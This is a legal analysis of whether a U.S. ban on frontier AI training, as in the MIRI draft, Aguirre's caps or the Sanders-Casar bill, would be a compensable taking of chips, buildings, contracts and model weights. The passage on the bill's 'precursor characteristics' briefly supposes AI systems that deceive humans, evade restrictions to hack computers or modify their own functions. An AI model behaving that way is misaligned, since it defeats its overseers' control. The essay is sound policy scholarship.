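# The denominator problem: would a ban on frontier AI that leaves tool AI lawful be a taking of property?

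## Why a takings claim depends on what the loss is divided by

In United States property law, the denominator problem is the question of which property a court should measure a loss against when an owner claims that a regulation has destroyed the property's value. The court could consider the restricted piece alone or everything the owner holds around it. That choice can settle the case, because the same dollar loss may be the full value of a small piece but only a minor share of a larger one. The problem arose in disputes over land, including coal seams, the air above a railway terminal and lots beside a river. It would arise again if Congress banned the training of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems and left other AI lawful. Companies could then ask the government to pay them for their losses on buildings and chips they had bought for the banned work.

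An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers. Training is the computation that creates or improves a model by adjusting those numbers. Inference is the computation that runs a finished model for its users, as when a chatbot answers a question. Engineers measure both in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Bans often limit the total FLOP that a developer may use to train one model. For a sense of scale, ten thousand chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days.

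Superintelligence-directed training means training that a ban forbids because it aims at AI that surpasses humans across most tasks, or because it exceeds a limit set to prevent such AI. Tool AI, which the ban would leave lawful, is AI that its makers keep controllable by limiting its autonomy, generality or capability. Idled compute is the chips and data centers that companies used or built for the forbidden training. The term may overstate the harm, since the same hardware can often run inference or train smaller models. A retained use is any such use that stays lawful and has economic value.

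### Seizure, regulatory taking and total taking

The Takings Clause is the last clause of the Fifth Amendment: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." As Frisch (2017) explains in *What Is the Relevant Parcel?*, the government may do what it wants under the clause so long as it pays compensation. The Fourteenth Amendment extends the same duty to the states.

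If federal agents seized a company's chips, the government would owe their value, and no court would need to ask what share of the company's property the chips made up. The U.S. Supreme Court restated in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) that the government must pay for what it takes. Frisch adds that a permanent physical occupation counts as a taking even when it costs the owner very little.

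Under a training ban, by contrast, the company still owns its chips and controls its building, but loses one way of using them. Such a restriction is a regulatory taking if it burdens property so heavily that the Constitution requires compensation. Courts have two tests for this, which the U.S. Supreme Court summarized in *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017). Under the total-taking rule, from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the government must normally pay, without the court weighing other factors, when a regulation "denies all economically beneficial or productive use of land". The main exception is for uses that the owner's title never included. For lesser losses, courts apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Company v. City of New York* (1978). They weigh the regulation's economic impact on the claimant, how far it interferes with distinct investment-backed expectations,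 and the character of the government action.

Owners have good reason to want the total-taking rule. In three federal appeals courts through 2011, owners won four of the 41 Penn Central claims that judges decided on the merits, according to a count cited in an article the Federalist Society published before the *Murr* decision. One of those courts was the Federal Circuit, which would hear appeals over a federal AI ban. The count understates the test's value to owners because, as the article also notes, many claims survive long enough to produce a settlement or a favorable jury verdict. Still, a company's lawyers would first try to define the property so that the ban leaves nothing of it.

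### The fraction

Judges and scholars write the loss as a fraction:

loss = (value before − value after) / value before

Strictly, "value before" is the but-for value, or what the property would have been worth if the government had not adopted the regulation. The numerator is the value the regulation removes. The denominator is the pre-regulation value of the unit of property the court has chosen. A 2017 *Harvard Law Review* comment on *Murr v. Wisconsin* uses the same two terms and calls the test for the correct denominator "elusive".

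Suppose a company owns a training hall worth $1 billion on a campus worth $10 billion, including the hall. A ban reduces the hall's value by $900 million and doesn't affect the value of the rest of the campus. The same $900 million loss is 90% of the hall's value (900/1,000) but only 9% of the campus's value (900/10,000).

Neither figure is a total loss. The hall keeps $100 million of value, presumably because someone would pay to do lawful work in it, so even the 90% figure probably leaves the owner with the Penn Central test. To claim a 100% loss, the owner has to define the property as something the ban makes worthless, such as the right to run the forbidden training in that hall, which was worth $900 million the day before the ban and nothing the day after. Treating the restricted part, use or period as a separate property in this way is called severance. The government argues for a larger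 property. If the whole company is worth $300 billion and a court accepts it as the property, the loss falls to 0.3%.

The results can look arbitrary. In the Federalist Society's example, a rule forbids all use of one acre. An owner who has only that acre loses the use of all their land, while an owner with ten acres, including that one, loses the use of a tenth. The first may receive full compensation and the second none, though both lose the use of the same amount of land.

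The denominator mostly determines whether the government owes compensation. If it does, the amount depends roughly on the numerator, the loss, which in the example is $900 million whichever unit the court picked.

### The coal under the Mahons' house

The argument over what to divide the loss by goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Pennsylvania Coal Company v. Mahon* (1922). According to Frisch, the Court had until then read the Takings Clause to require payment only for physical invasions and appropriations.

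In 1878 the coal company sold the surface of some land in Pennsylvania but kept the right to remove all the coal under it. The buyer accepted the risk and waived any claim for damage from the mining. The Mahons later owned the surface and a house on it. In May 1921 the state enacted the Kohler Act, which prohibited mining anthracite in a way that made houses, streets or public buildings sink. The company gave notice that it meant to mine under the house, and the Mahons sued to stop it. The trial court refused, holding the Act unconstitutional as applied to the case. The state's supreme court disagreed and ruled for the Mahons.

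Before the U.S. Supreme Court, the company's lawyers relied on an unusual feature of Pennsylvania law, which recognized three separate estates in mining land: the surface, the minerals, and the right to have the surface supported from below. An owner could sell the support right on its own. On this view, the Act took a whole item of the company's property, not just part of one, and gave it to the Mahons without compensation.

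Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, conceded that "Government hardly could go on" if it had to pay for every fall in value caused by a change in the law. But he thought the government's freedom from paying had limits, and that the extent of the loss in value was one fact to consider in finding them. His general rule was that "if regulation goes too far it will be recognized as a taking". Legal Planet's *Reflections on a Century of Regulatory Takings Law* (2022) describes this rule as novel at the time because it applied even to laws that protect public health and safety.

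Holmes found that the Kohler Act went too far. The Act purported to abolish "a very valuable estate", and he reasoned that making coal commercially impracticable to mine had very nearly the same effect, for constitutional purposes, as destroying it. He saw only a limited public interest in the Act, because the case concerned one private house and the company's notice could protect the people in it.

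Holmes implicitly measured the loss against only the coal that had to stay in the ground, which made the loss total or nearly total. Justice Louis Brandeis disagreed in his dissent. "But values are relative", he wrote, and the proper comparison was "with the value of the whole property". He argued that an owner could not gain rights against the public by dividing land into surface and subsoil, just as a landowner could not defeat a city's limit on building heights by selling everything above one hundred feet. He added that, for all the record showed, the coal left in place might be negligible compared with the whole property, or even with just the coal that the company could still lawfully extract.

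Brandeis also made an argument that did not depend on calculating the loss. He argued that a restriction that protects the public from danger is not a taking, even when it removes the only profitable use of the property. If mining released poisonous gases, for example, the state could stop it without buying the coal fields. Lawyers defending a ban on dangerous training would surely make the same argument. The argument did not persuade the Court in 1922, and under the later total-taking rule it seems to help only where the forbidden use was never part of the owner's title.

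Each side would borrow from *Mahon*. A company would present the forbidden training as a valuable estate in its own right. Government counsel would point to what the chips can still lawfully do, and then add in the rest of the campus. The company's analogy is weaker than it first appears, because Holmes was dealing with a right that state law already recognized as an estate in land, and a right to train a model above a certain number of FLOP has no such history.

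### Michelman's question

The terms numerator and denominator came later, in a 1967 *Harvard Law Review* article by the legal scholar Frank Michelman. He observed that courts spoke of the size of an owner's loss without saying what they were comparing it with. He treated the loss in value as the numerator and asked what the denominator was. One candidate was the owner's whole wealth or income, which would at least connect compensation to the ability to bear a loss, but the decisions did not fit that measure. A rule that prevented all use of an isolated plot worth a few thousand dollars would probably require payment, while a zoning rule could cost another owner a six-figure sum without requiring payment, as long as the land kept some use and some market value. Courts were evidently picking out a particular "thing" and asking how much of it had been lost, and Michelman found it hard to see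 what that had to do with justice.

It was also unclear how to identify the property against which the loss should be measured. If the government forbids all use of one quarter of a farm, it can hardly avoid paying by pointing to the other three quarters, so the reach of the restriction seems to define the property. But if the same reasoning applies to kinds of use, every restriction becomes total. A ban on removing gravel destroys all the gravel rights, and a ban on running a foundry destroys all the foundry rights. Michelman asked why the reach of a regulation should sometimes define the property by area but not by function.

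A data center can raise the puzzle in both forms. An order to close one hall resembles closing a quarter of the farm. A limit on the FLOP that go into any one model is closer to the gravel ban, because it restricts a use without closing any particular room or rack. Most AI bans that work through such limits would therefore fall on the functional side of Michelman's line, where owners would find it harder to sustain a claim of total loss.

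The Supreme Court has mostly sided with Brandeis. In *Penn Central* the owners of Grand Central Terminal in New York argued that the city had taken their air rights by making the building a landmark, which kept them from building above it. The Court refused to "divide a single parcel into discrete segments" and looked at "the parcel as a whole". It used the city tax block as the parcel and, Frisch complains, never explained why. In 1987, in another Pennsylvania coal case, *Keystone Bituminous Coal Association v. DeBenedictis*, the Court quoted Michelman's phrase about the denominator. According to the *Murr v. Wisconsin* comment, it also declined to treat the support right as a separate unit, although state law still recognized it as a distinct interest. The loss in *Mahon* had looked complete largely because the support right was treated separately. *Keystone* did not give a rule for choosing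 the unit, and in 2001 the justices still called the proper denominator a "difficult, persisting question". In 2017 *Murr* gave courts a set of factors for land, including lot lines and physical terrain, which chips do not have.

### Where the claim would go, and what it could win

A company that claimed a federal ban had taken its property would sue for inverse condemnation, seeking the value of property the government has taken without starting proceedings to acquire it. It would sue under the Tucker Act of 1887. The Act's present text, in the U.S. Code's *Claims against United States generally; actions involving Tennessee Valley Authority*, lets the Court of Federal Claims decide claims against the United States founded on the Constitution. According to LSU Law's *The Tucker Act*, the Act also waives sovereign immunity, the government's protection from being sued without its consent, and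 appeals go to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit.

An owner who wins a takings claim usually receives money. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Knick v. Township of Scott, Pennsylvania* (2019), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an owner has a claim as soon as the government takes property without paying, but that courts will not block the government's action so long as the owner has some way to obtain compensation afterwards. The Tucker Act provides one. An AI company that won its claim could therefore expect a payment from the United States, but the training ban would stay in force during the suit and ordinarily after it. When the coal company won on the same theory in 1922, the Court reversed the decree against it and awarded it no compensation.

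Takings claims over state bans would follow a different procedure. Since *Knick*, an owner can bring a takings claim against a local government in federal district court without first seeking compensation in state court.

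## Reading a ban for what it forbids and what it leaves lawful

Calculating the fraction requires knowing which uses a ban removes and which it leaves. Congress had not enacted a ban on superintelligence-directed training by early December 2026, but three proposals are detailed enough to analyze as if they were statutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Earlier that year, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed two caps on computation in an essay. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2026.

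The verbs in a ban determine which acts it forbids. A ban on developing a model leaves the owner of a finished one free to run it, while a ban on possessing it does not. The trigger determines which models the ban covers. If the trigger is a compute limit, an owner can check it before starting a training run, because the planned FLOP are known. If it is a phrase such as "surpasses humans", someone has to judge whether the model meets it, and the owner may learn the answer only after paying for the training. The reader also has to check how long the restriction lasts and whether an official can lift it. A use that needs a license is only provisionally lawful, since the regulator may refuse the license.

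The same rule can also affect different assets differently. Suppose a company owns the ten thousand chips from the earlier example and the building that houses them. At full speed, the chips together perform about 10^19 operations a second. The company sells access to a finished model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, or about 46 days on those chips at that rate. It plans to train a successor with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and it employs researchers who look for better training methods.

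### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China. Members would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the draft agreement's "Strict Threshold." Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Because the agreement is between states, an American company would bring its takings claim over the federal law that implemented the agreement.

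The planned successor is 200 times over the Strict Threshold, so the company would have to abandon it. The company could keep training on the same chips, because the limit applies to each run and not to the hardware. The chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours and 10^22 in about 17 minutes, so in principle the company could complete some 315 runs a year just under the Strict Threshold, if the coalition approved them all. Whether customers would pay for that many small models is a question of market value and needs separate evidence.

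The coalition would also prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip about as fast as the chips assumed here, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the Strict Threshold but could reach the lower threshold in a week. The company in the example has 625 times the limit, so it would have to do all its lawful computing under monitoring.

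This rule could affect the value of the building and the chips differently. The plan calls for coalition members to locate and consolidate existing chips. If officials approved the company's building as a monitored facility, it would remain a working data center. If they moved the chips elsewhere, the chips would keep their lawful uses, but the building would be left without them. Inspectors would also have ongoing physical access until engineers develop tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms that can distinguish inference from training. The company's lawyer would list that access separately, because it might count as a physical taking.

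The agreement would restrict finished models much less. Scher and colleagues want it to preserve access to current AI, and they apply the Strict Threshold to new training, so the company could keep selling a model that it would no longer be allowed to train. This is probably the most important distinction in the draft for takings purposes, because the company already earns money by using its chips for inference on existing models.

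The research limits are harder to list. They cover work that advances toward superintelligence or endangers verification. The drafters describe the limits as narrowly targeted, but they worry specifically about better training methods, which would let developers build more capable models without exceeding the FLOP limit. The company's researchers would probably have to stop their present work, though they could still build applications on existing models.

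These lists could change, since the parties could revise the thresholds after the agreement took effect and the research restrictions might expand. Scher and colleagues expect that, by the time the agreement takes effect, progress will have made models at the Strict Threshold more capable than today's models of that size, perhaps by a lot, so permitted training could be worth more than it now looks. They also concede that the agreement would forgo beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets, which an owner's lawyers would surely quote.

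### Aguirre's two caps

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre, a co-founder of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues for building tool AI instead, and proposes hard caps of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one. He would forbid training or deploying a model over either cap until governments agree internationally to lift that cap.

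The caps would hardly affect the example company. Its successor system would use a fifth of the training cap, and the company's chips would need more than three years at full speed to use all of it. Running every chip at once would reach a tenth of the other cap. Aguirre wants companies to account for the computation they use, but his proposal has no 16-chip rule that would force the hardware into a monitored facility.

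For a larger company, the cap's effect would depend on what counts as one system. Suppose the company runs a million chips of the same speed, with a combined speed of 10^21 operations a second, and uses them to serve thousands of copies of a model to different customers. All of that inference stays lawful if the cap applies to each copy, but nine-tenths of the capacity would be unlawful to use if the cap applies to everything the company runs at once. The first reading fits Aguirre's purpose better, since he wants to limit how powerful any one system becomes, but a statute would have to define "system".

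Below the caps, Aguirre would regulate a system more heavily the more it combines the three dangerous properties. Developers of systems strong in all three would face the strictest approval rules and strict liability, meaning liability for harm without proof of fault. Approval and insurance could make some products unprofitable, and that loss would belong in the numerator. These conditions still differ in kind from a ban, because a company that meets them may continue the work.

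### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders-Casar bill combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing system. The permanent ban depends on the definition of superintelligence, which the bill's sponsors have worded in more than one way. They announced the bill on September 3, 2026, before releasing its full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Their summary from that day, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The accompanying press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, instead refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

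Accounts of the bill unveiled on September 23 use the higher standard. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the text as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) and *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) also describe a system that exceeds human ability. A separate part of the definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

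Whether the ban covers products already on sale could depend on whether its definition requires matching human performance or exceeding it. The strongest general-purpose models of late 2026 write software, translate, summarize and answer hard exam questions at least as well as most people do. Under the September 3 wording, a court could quite easily find that they match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Under the later wording, it would have to decide which humans to compare them with and what counts as "most" domains. A model may beat the average adult at most office tasks without beating the best specialist in most professions. Comparing models with specialists better fits the ordinary idea of superintelligence, and would probably leave today's products outside the definition.

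The clause about easy modification would have been a particular problem for tool AI, because developers can make a tool by restricting a capable general model, for instance by denying it internet access or limiting it to a single subject. If someone could easily remove those restrictions, the tool would arguably count as superintelligence under the first summary whenever the underlying model did.

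The pause instead uses a numerical threshold. Stan reports that it would cover work on advanced systems, defined as those that took 10^25 or more operations to train. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before releasing a system to the public.

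The pause would immediately stop the example company's work on the successor, with no fixed date for starting again. The finished model also counts as advanced, at four times the limit, but both outlets describe a pause on development, which suggests that the company could keep running that model during the pause. The company would need a charter to keep selling it afterwards. It could use its chips to train models below 10^25 FLOP, each taking up to about twelve days, and to run any model that the permanent ban did not cover.

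### The precursor characteristics

That last condition matters more than it seems to, because the permanent ban extends beyond superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and bars any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. Deployment includes use inside the company.

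The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the capacity to circumvent restrictions to hack into computers, and Roll Call mentions the capacities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. These tests measure what a system can do, so a model trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP might fail them.

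Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' present models. Its best evidence comes from the sponsors, who wrote in a September press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. It is debatable whether a doubling is a great acceleration, but, as Reason points out, the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

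Automating the process of research could also be read more narrowly, to mean carrying out all of it, from choosing a question to training the next model, and not just writing code for a human researcher. Judges generally try to read a statute so that each part has some effect. The bill also sets up charters for companies that build or sell systems above 10^25 FLOP, and those charters would have little purpose if nearly every such system were already illegal. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs.

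These arguments help the government more with some traits than with others. Almost any chatbot can produce what looks like a deliberate falsehood if a user asks it to play a liar, so the ban would have to define "deceive humans" narrowly to keep ordinary chatbots lawful. The ban could also cover a narrow medical tool. Software that designs drug molecules might help someone design a toxic one, and a strict regulator could treat that as assistance with chemical weapons, even if the software has little autonomy.

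The fate of a model that fails the test also matters. In their summary, Sanders and Casar say the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of superintelligence. The chips would survive either way. Removal might leave the company with a weaker product that it could still sell, but destruction would leave it with no model, which raises the question of a total taking of the weights, the numbers that make up the model.

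The penalties could further shrink the list of lawful uses in practice. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Criminal liability would extend to reckless violations, according to Reason. A cautious company might switch off a model that a court would eventually have found lawful. The government's lawyers could not simply point to a use that is permitted on paper if no sensible owner would risk it.

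The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, Cappelletti reports, and a narrower one may replace it. Casar said in November that he wanted a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Such a bill could leave many more uses lawful, since it might not restrict ordinary training or inference, but much would depend on how it defined recursive self-improvement. The present bill uses the term once and never defines it, according to Reason.

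### The limits against models already on sale

Comparing the FLOP limits with real products is hard because companies often keep their training compute secret. Scher and colleagues had confident estimates for only some models. They put DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

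| Limit for one model | Effect | Time on the ten thousand chips | Which of the four models exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI draft: approval and monitoring | 17 minutes | All four |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft: prohibition | 28 hours | All four |
| 10^25 FLOP | Sanders-Casar: pause, then charter | 12 days | Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 4 |
| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre: prohibition | 3.2 years | None |

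All four models are older than the leading products of late 2026, some of which may have passed Aguirre's cap. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing at least fourfold a year. If that continued from Grok 4, the largest runs would have reached 10^27 FLOP around the start of 2026. The trend doesn't show whether any particular model passed the cap. Epoch AI also concluded, for example, that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, partly because developers were getting more out of later stages of training.

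A statute that copied Aguirre's limit in late 2026 might therefore take some existing models off the market, although the limit would have covered none of them when Aguirre proposed it. MIRI's much lower limit would not have that effect, because it applies to new training. The transition rule therefore matters more to owners than the size of the limit. It also matters how the statute counts further training. If it adds each update to a model's original total, a company could run a large old model but not improve it. If it counts each run separately, small updates would stay lawful.

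### The retained uses, side by side

The table lists the uses each text would still allow, on the most natural reading. "With permission" marks a use that an official could refuse.

| Asset or activity | MIRI draft | Aguirre's caps | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Inference and permitted training in monitored facilities; up to 16 H100-equivalents elsewhere | Inference up to 10^20 FLOP per second for one system; permitted training | Inference and training for systems outside the permanent ban |
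| Buildings | Monitored data center, if the chips stay; non-AI uses | Data center for AI or other work | Data center for lawful AI or other work |
| Existing models | Continued use | Continued use if under both caps | Continued use if outside the permanent ban; sale of advanced models with permission after the pause |
| New training | Below 10^22 FLOP freely; from there to 10^24 with permission | Up to 10^27 FLOP, with stricter conditions for riskier systems | Below 10^25 FLOP if no precursor trait appears; larger runs with permission after the pause |
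| Research | Applications and other work that neither advances toward superintelligence nor endangers verification | Work within the caps | Work that does not develop or fund a forbidden system |

Aguirre's proposal leaves tool AI fully lawful, since a company could train new tools at close to the largest scale known in 2025 and sell them. The main doubt is about models that have since exceeded the cap.

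MIRI's draft also leaves tool AI lawful, but mostly the tools that already exist. Companies could run current models and build products on them indefinitely, while any new model would have to be smaller than the ones people were using in 2025. An owner whose chips can serve customers keeps a real use for them, but one who built a facility solely for very large training runs is worse off and would need the coalition's approval to convert it.

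How much the Sanders-Casar bill leaves lawful depends on how its precursor list is read. On a narrow reading, companies could keep using existing models and training at small scale, and larger systems could follow under charter. On the broad reading suggested by the sponsors' press release, companies could not even possess many of the general-purpose models that would otherwise put the idled chips to lawful use. That would leave only narrow systems with no listed trait and computing that involves no AI. Government lawyers defending the bill against a takings claim would therefore have a reason to argue for the narrow reading, even if the regulators they represent preferred the broad one.

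## Identifying the property and who can claim for it

A company can recover under the Takings Clause only if it owned property the clause protects, no matter how few lawful uses a ban leaves. The Federal Circuit decides that question first. If the claimant had no protected property interest, the case ends before the court calculates any loss.

The Constitution protects property without defining it. Judges look mainly to state law and long-settled property rules to decide whether an interest counts as property. After a training ban, a company would list everything that had lost value, from its land to its expected profits, and courts would be much more likely to accept some of these claims than others.

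### Land, buildings and chips

Land and buildings are the easiest assets to establish as property, because most takings law developed in disputes over land. Tenants have property too, and in *Alamo Land & Cattle Company v. Arizona* (1976) the Supreme Court held that the government must pay a tenant for an unexpired lease when it condemns the land.

Chips are personal property, meaning movable things as opposed to land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), federal rules required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, and the Supreme Court held that the government owes compensation for taking someone's car just as it does for taking their home. The clause therefore covers chips, but a training ban, unlike the raisin rules, would leave the property with its owner. It is harder to say whether the total-taking rule protects movable property against mere regulation.

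Some developers don't own the chips they train on. They rent computing from a cloud company, or lease chips from a separate company that bought them with borrowed money. A developer that rents computing by the hour has only a contract, and contracts get much less protection from regulation.

### Contracts that a ban makes useless

The Supreme Court called valid contracts property in *Lynch v. United States* (1934), but a company usually recovers nothing when a regulation makes its contract worthless. The main authority for this rule is *Omnia Commercial Company v. United States* (1923).

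Omnia had a contractual right to buy a large quantity of steel plate below the market price. In 1917, before the steel company delivered any of it, the government requisitioned all the plate the company would produce the next year and forbade it to fill Omnia's order. The Supreme Court accepted that the contract was property but held that the government had taken only the steel. The requisition had made the contract impossible to perform, which Justice George Sutherland called "frustration" and distinguished from "appropriation".

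A developer with a ten-year contract to buy electricity for a training campus would be in a similar position. The government would not acquire the contract, although the ban would remove the developer's main reason for having it. The developer might not lose much if it could use the power for inference or resell it.

The facts of a Federal Circuit case, *Palmyra Pacific Seafoods v. United States* (2009), are closer to those of a data-center lease. The claimants held contract rights to use land on Palmyra, a Pacific atoll, as a base for commercial fishing. The Interior Department then banned commercial fishing in the surrounding waters, which left the base with little purpose. The court refused compensation because the government had regulated the fishing, not taken over the rights on land. A company that leased a data-center hall solely for large training runs would have to explain why its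 case was different.

Owners are more likely to win when Congress targets the contract right itself. In *Cienega Gardens v. United States* (2003), owners of subsidized apartment buildings had a contractual right to pay off their mortgages early, which would have freed them from limits on rent. Congress blocked that right, and the Federal Circuit found a taking. An AI ban drafted to cancel training leases would invite the same argument, while one drafted to prohibit the training itself would look more like *Omnia*.

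### Weights and methods as trade secrets

Model weights fit awkwardly into property law. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces weights. Patents cover only inventions that a company can define specifically, while much progress in AI comes from better data, more computation and know-how. It is also unclear whether the Takings Clause protects patents. The Federal Circuit held in 2006 that a patent owner could not bring a constitutional claim over the government's infringement, and in 2018 the Supreme Court described patents as "public franchises".

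That leaves trade secret law, which protects information that is valuable because its owner keeps it secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Company* (1984), the Supreme Court held that such information can be property under the Takings Clause. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides, and it had to submit the data to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell them. The agency could then disclose some of the data and use it when considering rivals' applications. Missouri law treated the data as property, and the Court found that the clause protected it even though it was intangible.

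Monsanto won only in part, however. The pesticide statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, and the Court held that breaking that guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted before or after those dates, because no guarantee covered it. The Sanders-Casar bill would create a similar exchange, since companies would submit their plans in return for permission to develop advanced systems. Developers would have a claim much like Monsanto's if the final statute guaranteed secrecy and officials later published the plans, but probably not if the statute contained no such guarantee.

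A training ban by itself harms a trade secret much less than disclosure does. The Court reasoned in *Monsanto* that the value of a trade secret lies in the right to keep others from using it, and disclosure destroys that right. A ban on large training runs would prevent a developer from using its method for those runs, but the method would still be secret, and the developer could still use it on smaller models if it worked at that scale.

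An order to destroy a model's weights would be different, because it would leave the developer with nothing to keep secret or use. The Sanders-Casar summary mentions destroying superintelligence, so that proposal may support the strongest trade-secret claim of the three. A developer that had already published its weights, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B, would have no such claim, because published information is no longer a trade secret.

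### xAI's claim against California

At least one AI developer has brought a takings claim based on trade secrets. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, is challenging California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources of the data and whether the developer bought or licensed it. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the disclosures would destroy its trade secrets and that the law compelled speech and was too vague.

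xAI brought the takings claim as applied to itself in its January motion for an injunction, so the claim depends on facts about xAI's own data. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, predicted that xAI would have trouble on that point. A company might have a secret technique for filtering data, for instance, but it could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the technique. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries.

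On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's complaint too abstract. The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. In a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge criticized its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court heard argument on November 18 and had published no decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

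In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected such a claim in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025), a takings challenge to an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report pricing information, including trade secrets, that the state may publish. According to the court's summary, which the drug makers' trade group PhRMA (2026) reprinted in an appendix, the judges treated the claim as a regulatory taking and found that none of the *Penn Central* factors supported it. PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and on June 22, 2026, the justices invited the federal government's views. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, reads the invitation as a sign that they are considering taking it.

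xAI supported PhRMA in *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (Burnham, Mehes and colleagues, 2026). The brief objects to the Ninth Circuit's view that companies in a highly regulated industry cannot reasonably expect their secrets to stay secret. California, it reports, has already used that reasoning against xAI, arguing that the company should have expected more regulatory scrutiny even though generative AI is new. Burnham and colleagues reply that pesticide makers had also worked under heavy regulation for decades when they won in *Monsanto*. That is true, but Monsanto won only for the years in which the statute had promised confidentiality, and the brief doesn't identify any similar promise from California.

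Even a victory for xAI would not directly help a developer facing a training ban, because AB 2013 makes information public but leaves the training lawful, whereas a ban would outlaw the training without making information public. Judging by the March ruling, though, a developer would still have to identify the particular weights or method it claims to have lost and show why keeping them secret was valuable.

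### Goodwill and expected profits

The largest losses from a ban might be the future profits that investors expected. In *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid Postsecondary Education Expense Board* (1999), a bank that sold savings products for college costs accused a Florida state agency of falsely advertising a competing program. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court that a business's assets, including its goodwill, are property, but that the activity of doing business or making a profit "is not property in the ordinary sense". The case arose under the Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause, but its reasoning extends easily to the Takings Clause, which also protects only property.

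Goodwill, roughly the value of customers' habit of coming back, is property, but owners have recovered for it mainly when the government took over the business itself. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and in *Kimball Laundry Company v. United States* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for the harm to its customer routes. By contrast, in *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the Army had taken land from a family that grew and canned corn there, and the Court allowed nothing for the loss of the canning business.

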